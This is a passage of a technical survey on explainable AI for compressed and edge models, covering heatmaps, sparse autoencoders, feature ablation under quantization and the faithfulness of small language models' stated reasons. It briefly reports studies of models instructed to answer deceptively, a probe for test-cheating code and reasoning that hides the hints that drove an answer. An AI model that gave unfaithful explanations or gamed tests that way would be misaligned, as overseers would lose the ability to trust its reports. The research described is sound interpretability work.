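Special chips help with some of this work, though the fastest chip for decisions may not be the fastest for explanations. In *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues ran a detector of emergency vehicles with Grad-CAM on a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a built-in graphics processor, and a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on chip for 8-bit networks. The Raspberry Pi was typically faster at detection alone, but the Jetson was faster with Grad-CAM because the Raspberry Pi had to split the processing.

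When the work is split, the heatmap may also explain a different model from the one that made the decision. This happens if the add-on chip decides with 8-bit weights while another processor computes the heatmap with the reference model's original weights. Ćojbašić and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and found them clear on both boards, but a visual check would not reveal such a mismatch.

### Choosing a heatmap for a microcontroller

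Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, propose a procedure for choosing an explanation method that fits on a microcontroller. They tried it on a compact image network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. A language model first suggests up to five methods, and fixed rules then reject those that the device can't run. The rules assume a generic microcontroller with 512 kB of RAM. They reserve 64 kB for the system, 64 kB for temporary data and 200 kB for the network, which leaves

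512 − 64 − 64 − 200 = 184 kB

for explanations. CAM needs an estimated 27.6 kB, so it passes. The rules allow Grad-CAM and two of its relatives only on a host computer. When one language model suggested five methods for use in a clinic, this requirement ruled out three of them.

The 27.6 kB estimate matches the size of 576 maps of 7 × 7 cells at one byte per cell, so it appears to assume 8-bit numbers. But the paper does not describe quantizing the network whose heatmaps it scored. Since heatmaps can change after quantization, a developer would have to repeat the scoring on the deployed model.

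Dehghani and colleagues scored 67 versions of seven methods on 2,004 photographs. Most versions simplify the CAM heatmap, a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Micro-CAM shrinks the grid, Binary-CAM switches each cell on or off at a threshold, and TopK-CAM keeps only the highest cells. The fidelity score combines the deletion, insertion and AOPC metrics. The stability score measures how similar a heatmap stays after a slight shift and some noise are applied to the photograph.

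| Heatmap | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Micro-CAM, 6 × 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| TopK-CAM, top 4% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Micro-CAM, 1 × 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A heatmap with one cell looks the same for every photograph, so it is perfectly stable but gives no information about the decision. It is a useful control for the removal test because all parts of the image tie for importance, so the test deletes them in an arbitrary order. The area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 1.37 for this heatmap and 0.97 for CAM, which is decent evidence that CAM finds areas that matter to this network.

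The researchers rescaled each of the three fidelity scores across the 67 versions before averaging them, so 0.94 does not mean that a heatmap is 94% faithful. Deletion in effect has two-thirds of the weight in this average, because AOPC and the area under the deletion curve measure almost the same thing. AOPC is the original output minus the average output during deletion, and the area under the curve is roughly that same average. The two scores add up to almost exactly 2.305 for all ten versions that the paper lists in detail, so AOPC adds almost no new evidence.

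The procedure compares versions on fidelity, stability and resource use, and drops one only if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A nearly uninformative heatmap, with a fidelity of 0.05, stayed on the list because its stability was perfect. A language model then applied stricter rules to make the final selection, choosing plain CAM for all three intended uses. For two of them, it also chose Binary-CAM as a more stable but less faithful alternative.

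Simplifying the heatmap saved no time. For a batch of 16 photographs, the network and the CAM heatmap together took between 43 and 45 ms. In the reported examples, Binary-CAM added 0.005 to 0.011 ms to this, and shrinking the grid to 5 × 5 added 0.203 ms. The paper does not report a time for the network alone, so these figures don't show how much time CAM itself adds to a decision.

The researchers measured the times in their own computing environment and estimated the memory figures, without running anything on a physical microcontroller. The study's results give good reason to try CAM first on a device this small, but they can't show that CAM would be fast enough there.

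### Faster versions of slow methods

Developers can try to speed up integrated gradients or SHAP. They can easily measure time and power, but they need a separate test to check whether the faster explanation is faithful.

Bhat and Raychowdhury reduce the number of steps in integrated gradients. The usual method spaces its steps evenly between the baseline and the input. In one of their examples, the network's confidence reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along and rose only to 0.89 over the rest. Their version divides the path into a few intervals, measures how much the confidence changes in each, and assigns steps in proportion to the square root of that change. If the confidence rises by 0.64 in one interval and 0.04 in a second, 100 steps split 80 to 20. Without the square root they would split 94 to 6, leaving too few for the second interval.

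On a graphics processor, this made the calculation 2.6 to 3.6 times faster. In the 50 ms example, 30 seconds would become 8 to 12 seconds. The researchers judged quality by how closely the scores φᵢ add up to the change in output:

δ = | Σφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′)) |

A small δ is a useful check that the attributions add up, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation is right. For the motor's reference score of 7, attributions of (4, 2, 1) add up correctly, but so do attributions of (0, 0, 7), which credit the whole score to the current.

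Faster hardware can speed up explanations with little change to the method. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote three explanation methods as matrix arithmetic for Google's TPU, a chip specialized for such arithmetic. For ten inputs to a large image network, integrated gradients took 443.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, 17.2 on a graphics processor and 4.5 on the TPU. The evidence that the explanations are good consists of examples. One heatmap highlights a cat's face, and an explanation of a malware detector picks out the moment when the malicious program sets its mode of attack. Both explanations are plausible, but either model could have relied on something else.

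*ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) replaced exact multiplication in the same three methods with approximate multiplication. Power use fell by nearly half, while the calculations took about as long as before. The paper assesses the resulting heatmaps by correlation and by a measure of image noise. The correlations printed for one example are practically zero, ranging from −0.005 to 0.025. Even the most precise setting, which the paper describes as equal to 32-bit arithmetic, reaches only 0.025, so this comparison can't distinguish a good approximation from a bad one. For a malware detector, the three largest of five scores kept the same order as in the exact version, but this is a single example.

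One method in both papers explains a network by finding a filter K that turns the input X into the output Y, written X ∗ K = Y. A further weakness of this method is that, for a single input and output, such a filter exists almost regardless of which network produced them. A close fit is evidence about the network only if the filter also predicts the network's outputs on other inputs.

A more drastic shortcut is to train a small second network to produce the explanations. Singh and Roy mention earlier work of this kind by Islam and colleagues. The second network learns from heatmaps made by a slow method, then predicts new ones in a single pass. If it runs as fast as the camera's main network, an explanation takes 50 ms instead of LIME's 50 seconds. But it is typically trained to match the slow method's heatmaps, including any mistakes in them. If its only input is the image, its heatmap also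 stays the same when a tester scrambles the main network's weights. Its heatmaps may still describe the main network fairly well, but developers have to check the second network again, and probably retrain it, whenever they compress or update the main one.

Dehghani and colleagues' fidelity scores come from removal tests, but the evidence for these faster methods is mostly similarity or a few convincing pictures. It would be more useful to run removal tests on the deployed model, comparing the fast heatmap, the slow heatmap and a random ranking. At 50 ms per run, this takes about 6 seconds per image. If the fast heatmap scores as well as the slow one, there is no reason to reject it because it looks different.

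### Explanations from a server

A device can also send its input to a server that computes the explanation. The server has enough power to run LIME, but sending the data off the device gives up some of the privacy that local processing was meant to protect. Singh and Roy propose a shared service that saves time by storing explanations and reusing them for similar inputs.

The service converts the new input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs, and finds the closest stored embeddings. It reuses a stored explanation if its input is close enough to the new one, the model makes the same prediction for both, and the explanation's fidelity score is high enough. If the model has changed since that explanation was stored, the service also makes 15 altered copies of the new input and compares the model's outputs on them with the outputs the explanation predicts.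 If no stored explanation qualifies, the service computes a new one.

In tests with factory equipment, vehicles and patient monitors, the service reused an explanation for 72% of requests. The average response took 42 ms, compared with 68 ms for nearby servers that stored nothing and 127 ms when devices produced their own explanations. When the model changed every six hours, the 15-copy check caught 95.5% of explanations that had become invalid. Singh and Roy warn that devices with less than 1 GB of memory may struggle to run even their part of the system, which rules out microcontrollers.

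Fidelity in these tests means how closely an explanation predicts the model's outputs. The service's explanations averaged 0.923, compared with 0.945 for explanations that a cloud server computed afresh. If the service's new explanations also scored 0.945, the reused ones must have averaged about 0.914. The average loss is small, but a few explanations could still be badly wrong.

The server can produce a wrong explanation if it holds the reference model while the device runs the compressed one. When all three of the motor's readings are high, both models raise the alarm, so comparing their decisions doesn't reveal the mismatch. The server's explanation would attribute the alarm to vibration alone, although the deployed model's alarm depends equally on all three readings. The 15-copy check might reveal the difference, but it runs only when the version number changes, and a developer may give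 both models the same number. The check also has to use outputs from the device, because using outputs from the server's copy would only compare that copy with itself. Fifteen runs at 50 ms take 0.75 seconds, which many devices could spare.

Reusing a stored explanation can give the wrong scores even when the server has the right model. Suppose the service has stored the deployed detector's explanation for (1, 1, 1), and the next alarm comes from (1, 1, 0). The inputs differ in one reading, and the model and prediction are the same. But the new alarm depends only on vibration and temperature, so its scores should be (½, ½, 0). The stored explanation gives a third of the credit to the current, which was normal.

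With photographs, the same fault could put the heatmap in the wrong place. Two pictures of a cracked casing may have similar embeddings even if the crack is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reused heatmap would then highlight undamaged metal. Singh and Roy's conditions require a stored explanation to be faithful for the new input, but their lookup procedure checks only the fidelity score saved with the old input, unless the model version has changed. Running the 15-copy check on every reused explanation would be slower but much safer.

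### Proving which model the explanation came from

A supplier could make decisions with one model and compute explanations from a more acceptable one, and trade secrecy would prevent the buyer from checking. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, is a short code computed from the model's weights. It keeps the weights secret, and the supplier can't later substitute different weights that match it. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that the supplier carried out a calculation correctly with the committed weights, without revealing them.

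In ExpProof, the calculation is LIME. The supplier publishes the commitment before any customer sends an input. For each request, the customer and the supplier both contribute to the random number that determines the altered copies of the input, so the supplier can't rerun LIME until it produces a convenient answer. The proof covers the choice of copies, the model's outputs on them and the linear model that LIME fits to those outputs. To save computation, it checks a bound on how far the supplied linear model can be from the best one instead of repeating the search for the best one.

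For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up to 13 KB of storage. A variant that starts LIME from the nearest point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes. The supplier's computations ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. An edge device could plausibly store a proof, and a phone might check one, but a microcontroller could not feasibly produce one. Proofs for an image network would presumably take far longer.

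The proof software also can't handle ordinary fractional numbers, so Yadav and colleagues had to round the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The proof therefore applies to the rounded model. A valid proof from a server does not show what is installed in the motor's alarm, so somebody still has to verify that the alarm runs the same weights and arithmetic.

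Even when the supplier uses the right model, the proof shows only that it computed LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate requirement and warn that a supplier could train a biased model to produce harmless explanations. A supplier could also commit to one of the models that fooled LIME and then give a valid proof that LIME produced the misleading explanation.

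## Readable internal features and the causes of a decision

A tester who has the model can read the numbers that pass between its layers, as well as its inputs and outputs. Suppose one of those numbers rises whenever a bearing is worn. "The network detected a worn bearing" explains the alarm only if later layers use that number, even though it looks like a far better explanation than a heatmap.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

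A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict a property a person can name. To build one, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations h at one layer, and trains weights w so that w·h is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Training the probe does not change the network. In the late 2010s, researchers used probes to look for grammatical categories and sentence length in networks that process language (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

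A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where each dᵢ is a fixed pattern across the layer's values, called a direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and total activity, so only a few of the thousands of features are active at once. There are usually more features than values in the layer, because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

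A feature's name describes when the feature is active, and it can be convincing without good reason. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure.

A sparse autoencoder is much larger than a probe. Gemma-2-2B, a language model small enough for a phone, passes 2,304 values from layer to layer for each token, so a probe needs about 2,300 weights. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features needs about 75 million, which is far too many for a microcontroller, though a developer can run it on a development computer.

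### A feature that nothing uses

Suppose the deployed motor detector has an inner layer that outputs four values: 3v, 3t, c and u. The value u is 1 if vibration and temperature are both high, and 0 otherwise, and an engineer would read it as "worn bearing". The next layer adds 3v, 3t and c and raises the alarm if the total is 4 or more. It gives u a weight of zero, perhaps because the layer came from a larger network that also named the fault.

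A probe for worn bearings can simply read u and be right on all eight inputs. The alarm also goes off every time u is 1, so "Alarm: worn bearing detected" would look right to a technician. Yet setting u to 0 changes no alarm at all. Another probe could reach the same perfect accuracy by adding 3v and 3t, which the alarm does use, so accuracy alone can't show which probe reads something that matters. (Some architectures avoid the problem by forcing every decision through named concepts.)

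*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined small language models that work through a problem in internal vectors instead of written steps. Earlier researchers had read those vectors as a search that follows several paths through a graph at once, but the study found the same pattern in a comparison model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it. Removing the vectors from a model called Coconut lowered its accuracy on graph problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it hardly needed them for that task. In a copy trained on arithmetic, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

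### Removing and replacing features

To find out whether a feature matters, a tester has to change it and watch the output. The tester runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same input and subtracts the feature's contribution at the chosen layer:

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, over the features i under test

The remaining layers continue from h̃. The effect of this procedure, called ablation, is the change in the output score or the share of decisions that flip.

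As in a removal test on inputs, the tester then needs a control, which here means removing an equal number of random features. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), removing 11 random neurons on simple story prompts left the probability of the predicted word at 99.8% of its original value. Removing 20 neurons that the researchers had selected as important typically cut it to 12%.

Side effects also need checking, because a flipped decision is weak evidence about the feature if ablation badly damages the network. The output should still be well formed, and unrelated outputs should hardly change. Ablating the chosen features should also not remove much more of the total activation than ablating the random ones.

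Instead of removing a feature, a tester can give it the value it had on another input (activation patching) or increase its value (steering). Patching avoids setting the feature to an artificial zero, but mixing values from two inputs can also produce a state that the later layers never processed in training, the same problem that baseline inputs can cause.

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary, meaning that the decision would not have happened without it. Patching and steering can test whether a feature is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the decision where the decision would not otherwise occur. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) pairs steering with ablation to test both.

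When the motor has high vibration, high temperature and normal current, its score is 6. Setting the vibration term, 3v, to 0 lowers the score to 3 and stops the alarm, so the vibration value is necessary in this case. It is not sufficient, because setting the same term to 3 in a healthy motor gives a score of only 3, which doesn't trigger the alarm.

When all three readings are high, removing any one of them does not stop the alarm, so no single reading is necessary. No single reading is sufficient either, although together they are the whole cause of the alarm. A tester who removed them one at a time and recorded only whether the alarm went off would find no cause. Recording the score as well would show each reading's contribution.

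Language models spread their computation in a similar way. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features for people's names in GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences that required choosing between two names. When a feature's name was the right answer, removing the feature lowered that name's lead by an average of 0.67 points on the model's internal scale. Otherwise, removing it had almost no effect. But the model still got 98% of the sentences right with fifteen such features removed at once. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains why removing a feature can understate its role: other features may carry the same information, or the model may recover it from another place in the text.

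Sometimes, though, a readable feature really does have little influence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 features chosen partly because they correlated with whether a model's answer was right. Removing them one at a time changed the error in the model's confidence by 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering with 50 to 300 of them together did not improve accuracy, which makes it less plausible that the single removals had little effect only because other features compensated.

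### A truth probe and the answers it predicts

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of test on a probe for truth. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which at 9 billion parameters and 16-bit precision is larger than the models that phones run. They gave it statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it chose "True" or "False". The probe, which used the activations at layer 20, distinguished true statements from false ones very well.

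They split the same activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is well above chance, but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

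Then they ablated sets of 16 features. The shift is the relative change in the probe's own reading.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe and strongly active | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A bigger disturbance can't explain why the features high in both rankings flipped more answers, because removing them took away only 5.7% of the activations' overall size, compared with 13.9% for the most aligned features.

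The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from removing 54 features that were high in both rankings. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The effect is real but smaller than the abstract suggests.

The top row also complicates the paper's title. Its features were also chosen using the probe, but the selection took into account how strongly each feature was active. Removing them flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe had therefore found something the model uses, but it would be a mistake to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone.

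The number of features removed also matters. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 features removed but fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A tester who tried only the largest set would have badly underestimated the effect of removing the smaller ones.

Every output was still "True" or "False", which the paper counts as full coherence. This is a weak test, since a model that always answered "False" would pass. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips did go from "True" to "False", and accuracy dropped from 40% to 33%. The features control a bias towards answering "True", and removing them does not make the model honest. A better check is the change in next-word probabilities, which was small overall and suggests a fairly local effect.

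An attempt with a second probe, which detects test-cheating code in the model Qwen3-8B, failed at an earlier step. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal, so removing features barely changed the probe's predictions on the real activations. A tester has to confirm that the autoencoder captured the signal before concluding that a feature has no effect.

### Several descriptions of one mechanism

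Even a clean ablation is compatible with more than one description of a layer. For example, two autoencoders could both rebuild the motor layer's 3v and 3t exactly while using different features. One might use a feature for vibration and a feature for temperature, while the other might use three features: vibration alone, temperature alone, and both together.

When both readings are high and the current is normal, removing either "vibration" from the first description or "both together" from the second stops the alarm. Ablation therefore supports both explanations, although the first cites two symptoms and the second cites a single condition.

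Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of a larger autoencoder's features were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Some of the larger autoencoder's features also broke down into combinations of the smaller one's. Probes can also rely on different features while reaching similar accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues trained another type of truth probe with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above, but the overlap between the top 30 features of two versions was as low as 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

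Lin and Liu sum up the objection as "Validation is not identification." An ablation shows that something changed, but to conclude that a named mechanism was responsible, a researcher must also assume that the ablation removed the whole concept, that no backup pathway took over, and that the autoencoder's features match the network's own. Lin and Liu want papers to list such assumptions and test at least one.

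An audit of ten papers found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The second audit therefore adds very little, though the logical point does not depend on it.

An intervention can also show that part of a model causes an output without showing what that part represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation system choose the masculine Spanish word for "the". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Changing the neuron changes the word, so the neuron is a cause, but it could stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. More ablations on the same data can't settle which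 it represents, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse could.

The usual reply is that a description can be useful without being the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school that judges interpretability by success on practical tasks, but they object that such success may not last. They cite probes built on autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They also accept that some tasks need a more exact description than others. Separating two classes requires a less exact description than steering a concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual feature.

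This seems the right way to settle the dispute for a device. Either description serves a technician who will open the motor's casing anyway, but the difference matters to an engineer who wants the alarm to ignore temperature. The second autoencoder splits temperature's effect between two features, so removing "temperature alone" would still let temperature affect the alarm through "both together".

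Small networks make it easier to rule out alternative explanations. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the behaviour survives when the tester replaces all activations outside it. Proving that no smaller part of the circuit would be enough requires testing every subset of its connections. This is manageable for a circuit with 13 connections, which has 8,192 subsets, but not for one with 400, which has 2⁴⁰⁰.

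### Influential neurons at 4 and 8 bits

All of this has to hold for the compressed model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* compares neurons in five language models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It uses integrated gradients to score neurons in an early, a middle and a late layer while the models answer yes-or-no questions. A neuron counts as influential if its score exceeds 80% of the highest score in its layer. The table gives the number of influential neurons over the whole question set.

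| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The two smallest models, which are the most likely to run on a phone, had a larger number of influential neurons after quantization. The paper suggests that rounding adds noise, which causes more neurons to contribute to the output. This is little more than a guess, because the paper tested only five models and the large ones were inconsistent: the number of influential neurons fell in the others but not in Llama-2-7B. The share of neurons that stayed near zero on every input barely changed, and the paper reports no major effect that should discourage quantization.

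These counts can't show whether the same neurons remain influential. Llama-2-7B has almost the same total at 8 bits as before rounding (1,279 against 1,280), but its early layer went from 66 influential neurons to 52 and its middle layer from 1,198 to 1,209, so at least some of them changed. Under the 80% rule, neurons can also drop off the list without having changed, as happens if rounding doubles the top neuron's score. An explanation that names a particular neuron therefore needs a test of that neuron.

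### Features after quantization

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) uses existing autoencoders to track individual features in Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan rounded each model's weights, then ran the original and rounded versions on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

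In Gemma-2-2B, 99.1% of the active features survived at 8 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits and 12.4% at 4 bits. The figures for Pythia-70M were similar, at 98.3%, 62.4% and 14.5%. Features with high peak activity survived best. Comparing a model with itself gave a perfect correlation, so the procedure does not introduce differences. The 8-bit results are reassuring. The 4-bit results are worrying, but Duan used simple rounding, and developers often use more careful methods at 4 bits.

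The title refers to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% although 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. But the uncompressed model was already predicting poorly, with a perplexity of 459 under one procedure and 46 under another, which makes this example weaker. Pythia's result at 7 bits is more believable. Its perplexity worsened by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features fell below the threshold.

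A feature can remain highly correlated with its original version and still affect decisions differently. In the motor's reference model the vibration value is 4v, and in the deployed model it is 3v. The two have a correlation of exactly 1, so the feature survives perfectly by Duan's measure. But removing it stops all four possible alarms in the reference model and only two of the four in the deployed model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Duan, 2026) also found that a feature's survival in pruned language models did not reliably predict its importance under ablation.

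Probes hold up fairly well when the model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this with fixed probes and found that quantization alone did limited damage, though the losses were more visible in the phone-sized Qwen2.5-3B, especially at 4 bits. Retraining a larger model on just 256 examples about refusing requests lowered its probes' performance by 8.1 points, so a developer who both fine-tunes and quantizes should probably worry more about the fine-tuning. A working probe shows only that the concept remains readable.

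Features that survive individually may also fail in combination. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that several small models at 4 bits could still write rare words but had become worse at defining them. It proposes, but did not test, that a definition needs many features at once, each of which is slightly blurred. If each of three features is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

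### A circuit that moved and a circuit that vanished

Distillation tests circuits more directly, because the student may have fewer layers than the teacher. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with the 6-layer DistilGPT-2 on two circuits that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2. Both circuits need attention heads (the parts of a layer that select which earlier words to draw on) from layers that DistilGPT-2 lacks.

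One circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is Anna. GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other in 94.8% of cases. DistilGPT-2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2, did so in 35.2%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. None of DistilGPT-2's attention heads performed the function of the GPT-2 heads it lacked.

The other circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Its accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. A head in the student's layer 4 had replaced one in the teacher's layer 9, and their attention patterns had a correlation of 0.945. An explanation based on layer 9 would refer to a layer the student doesn't have, even though the student still handles the task.

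Similar attention does not prove a similar function. In the names task, the attention of some student heads correlated with that of the teacher's heads at up to 0.78, yet those student heads failed to pick out the right name. The stronger evidence for the years circuit is that the layer-4 head also contributes directly to the student's answers. A simple accuracy test on the names task would have revealed which circuit was lost without looking inside the network, although perplexity would not have, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka stress.

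### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that ablates the same features before and after quantization and reports the effect sizes. Duan names causal tests as the next step. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) comes closest, reporting that removing a direction linked to refusal from a model's activations still suppressed refusals of harmful requests at every precision tested. But it withholds the rates and warns against comparing precisions, so the effect may have weakened considerably at lower precision.

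A proper experiment would start with features that passed the causal test in the reference model, such as Tiwari and colleagues' 16 features from both rankings. The tester would quantize the model with the developer's own method and check that the autoencoder still rebuilds the activations. The tester would then ablate the same features in both models on the same inputs and, as a control, ablate random features that remove a similar amount of activation.

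*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) uses two further controls that would help. One replaces rounding with random noise of the same size, to show whether quantization has any effect beyond that of the noise. The other protects a circuit's heads by keeping them at 8 bits while the rest of the model uses fewer, and compares this with protecting the same number of random heads. If protecting the circuit restores the behaviour and protecting random heads does not, rounding in that circuit probably caused the loss.

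If the chosen features flip about 12% of answers in both models and random ones flip about 1%, the explanation carries over, at least for those inputs. If the chosen features flip only 2% in the quantized model, the tester should search its other features and layers before deciding that it has lost the concept, since the function may have moved as it did in DistilGPT-2. The final run also has to use the device's own arithmetic. Duan converted the rounded weights back to fractional numbers before running the models, which a microcontroller limited to integers can't do.

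## Reasons that small language models give in words

Ablating a feature requires access to the network's internal values. Someone using an assistant on a phone usually has only the text on the screen, so the obvious way to find out why the assistant gave an answer is to ask it. Suppose a technician shows a small language model the motor's log, which records high vibration, a hot casing and normal current, and asks whether to stop the motor. The model replies, "Yes, because the vibration is high." This explanation is much easier to understand than a heatmap, but it doesn't record how the model arrived at "Yes".

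A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the network on all the text so far and adds a likely next token. The answer "Yes" comes from one run, and the reason after it comes from later runs. Those runs can use stored results from earlier ones, so the reason may be accurate. But no step looks up what produced "Yes" and reports it. A model could learn from maintenance manuals to give vibration as the reason, even if its answer depended on the temperature.

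*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* raises the concern that quantization, a form of compression, might make unfaithful explanations more common. Its reasoning is that developers train models directly to do tasks well, while the ability to explain answers faithfully develops only indirectly.

### Before and after the answer

A reason written after the answer cannot have caused it. At best it is an accurate description of something that has already happened.

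Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can help determine the answer because the model reads it back when producing the answer. For example, to multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then write their sum. But a model may have settled on its answer before writing the first step, in which case the reasoning is an after-the-fact justification. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this post-hoc reasoning in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.

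Nobody can tell by reading a model's written reasons whether they match how it reached its answer, so researchers test them by changing something and seeing how the answer or the explanation changes. Most of these tests only require running the model, which makes them practical for a compressed model on a phone.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester asks a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. For example, the technician could add to the log, "The senior engineer thinks the motor is fine." If the reply changes to "No, because the current is normal", the explanation has left out the engineer's opinion.

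Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then measured how often the reasoning included an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint.

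The two smallest models with a published size, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B, acknowledged the hint in 56.9% and 60.9% of cases. Across all 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained very little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The type of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged the leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases but their supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

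A hint test covers only the influence that the tester planted. A model that always mentions the professor may still leave out the factors that affect its ordinary answers, such as the length of the log or the order of the options. The test also gives no evidence about explanations when the hint does not change the answer.

### Changing the input to flip the answer

The tester can also ask the model for a small change to the input that would reverse its answer, then run the model on the changed input. For the motor, the model might propose changing "vibration high" to "vibration normal". If the model still answers "Yes" to the new log, its explanation was wrong. This is the most direct of the tests because the explanation is a prediction that a single run can check. The test also works on the compressed model, where the right answer may have changed, as it did for the motor detector.

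An explanation can make a correct prediction and still be incomplete. When only vibration and temperature are high, removing either one stops the deployed detector's alarm, so an explanation that names only vibration passes even though temperature matters just as much. A language model might also propose a good change from general knowledge. Anyone who knows what a film review is can make a favourable one hostile without knowing how a particular classifier works.

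The test is even weaker if the change is large. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* asked Llama3-8B to edit news articles so that the model would label their topic differently. The edits flipped the label 48.8% of the time, but the average number of word-level changes was 1.54 times the length of the original article, so the model had often written something close to a new article. After 4-bit quantization with one common technique, the flip rate rose to 65.2%, while the edits became slightly longer and less fluent. The flip rate alone would make quantization seem to improve the explanations, so a tester also needs to limit the size of the edit.

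### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

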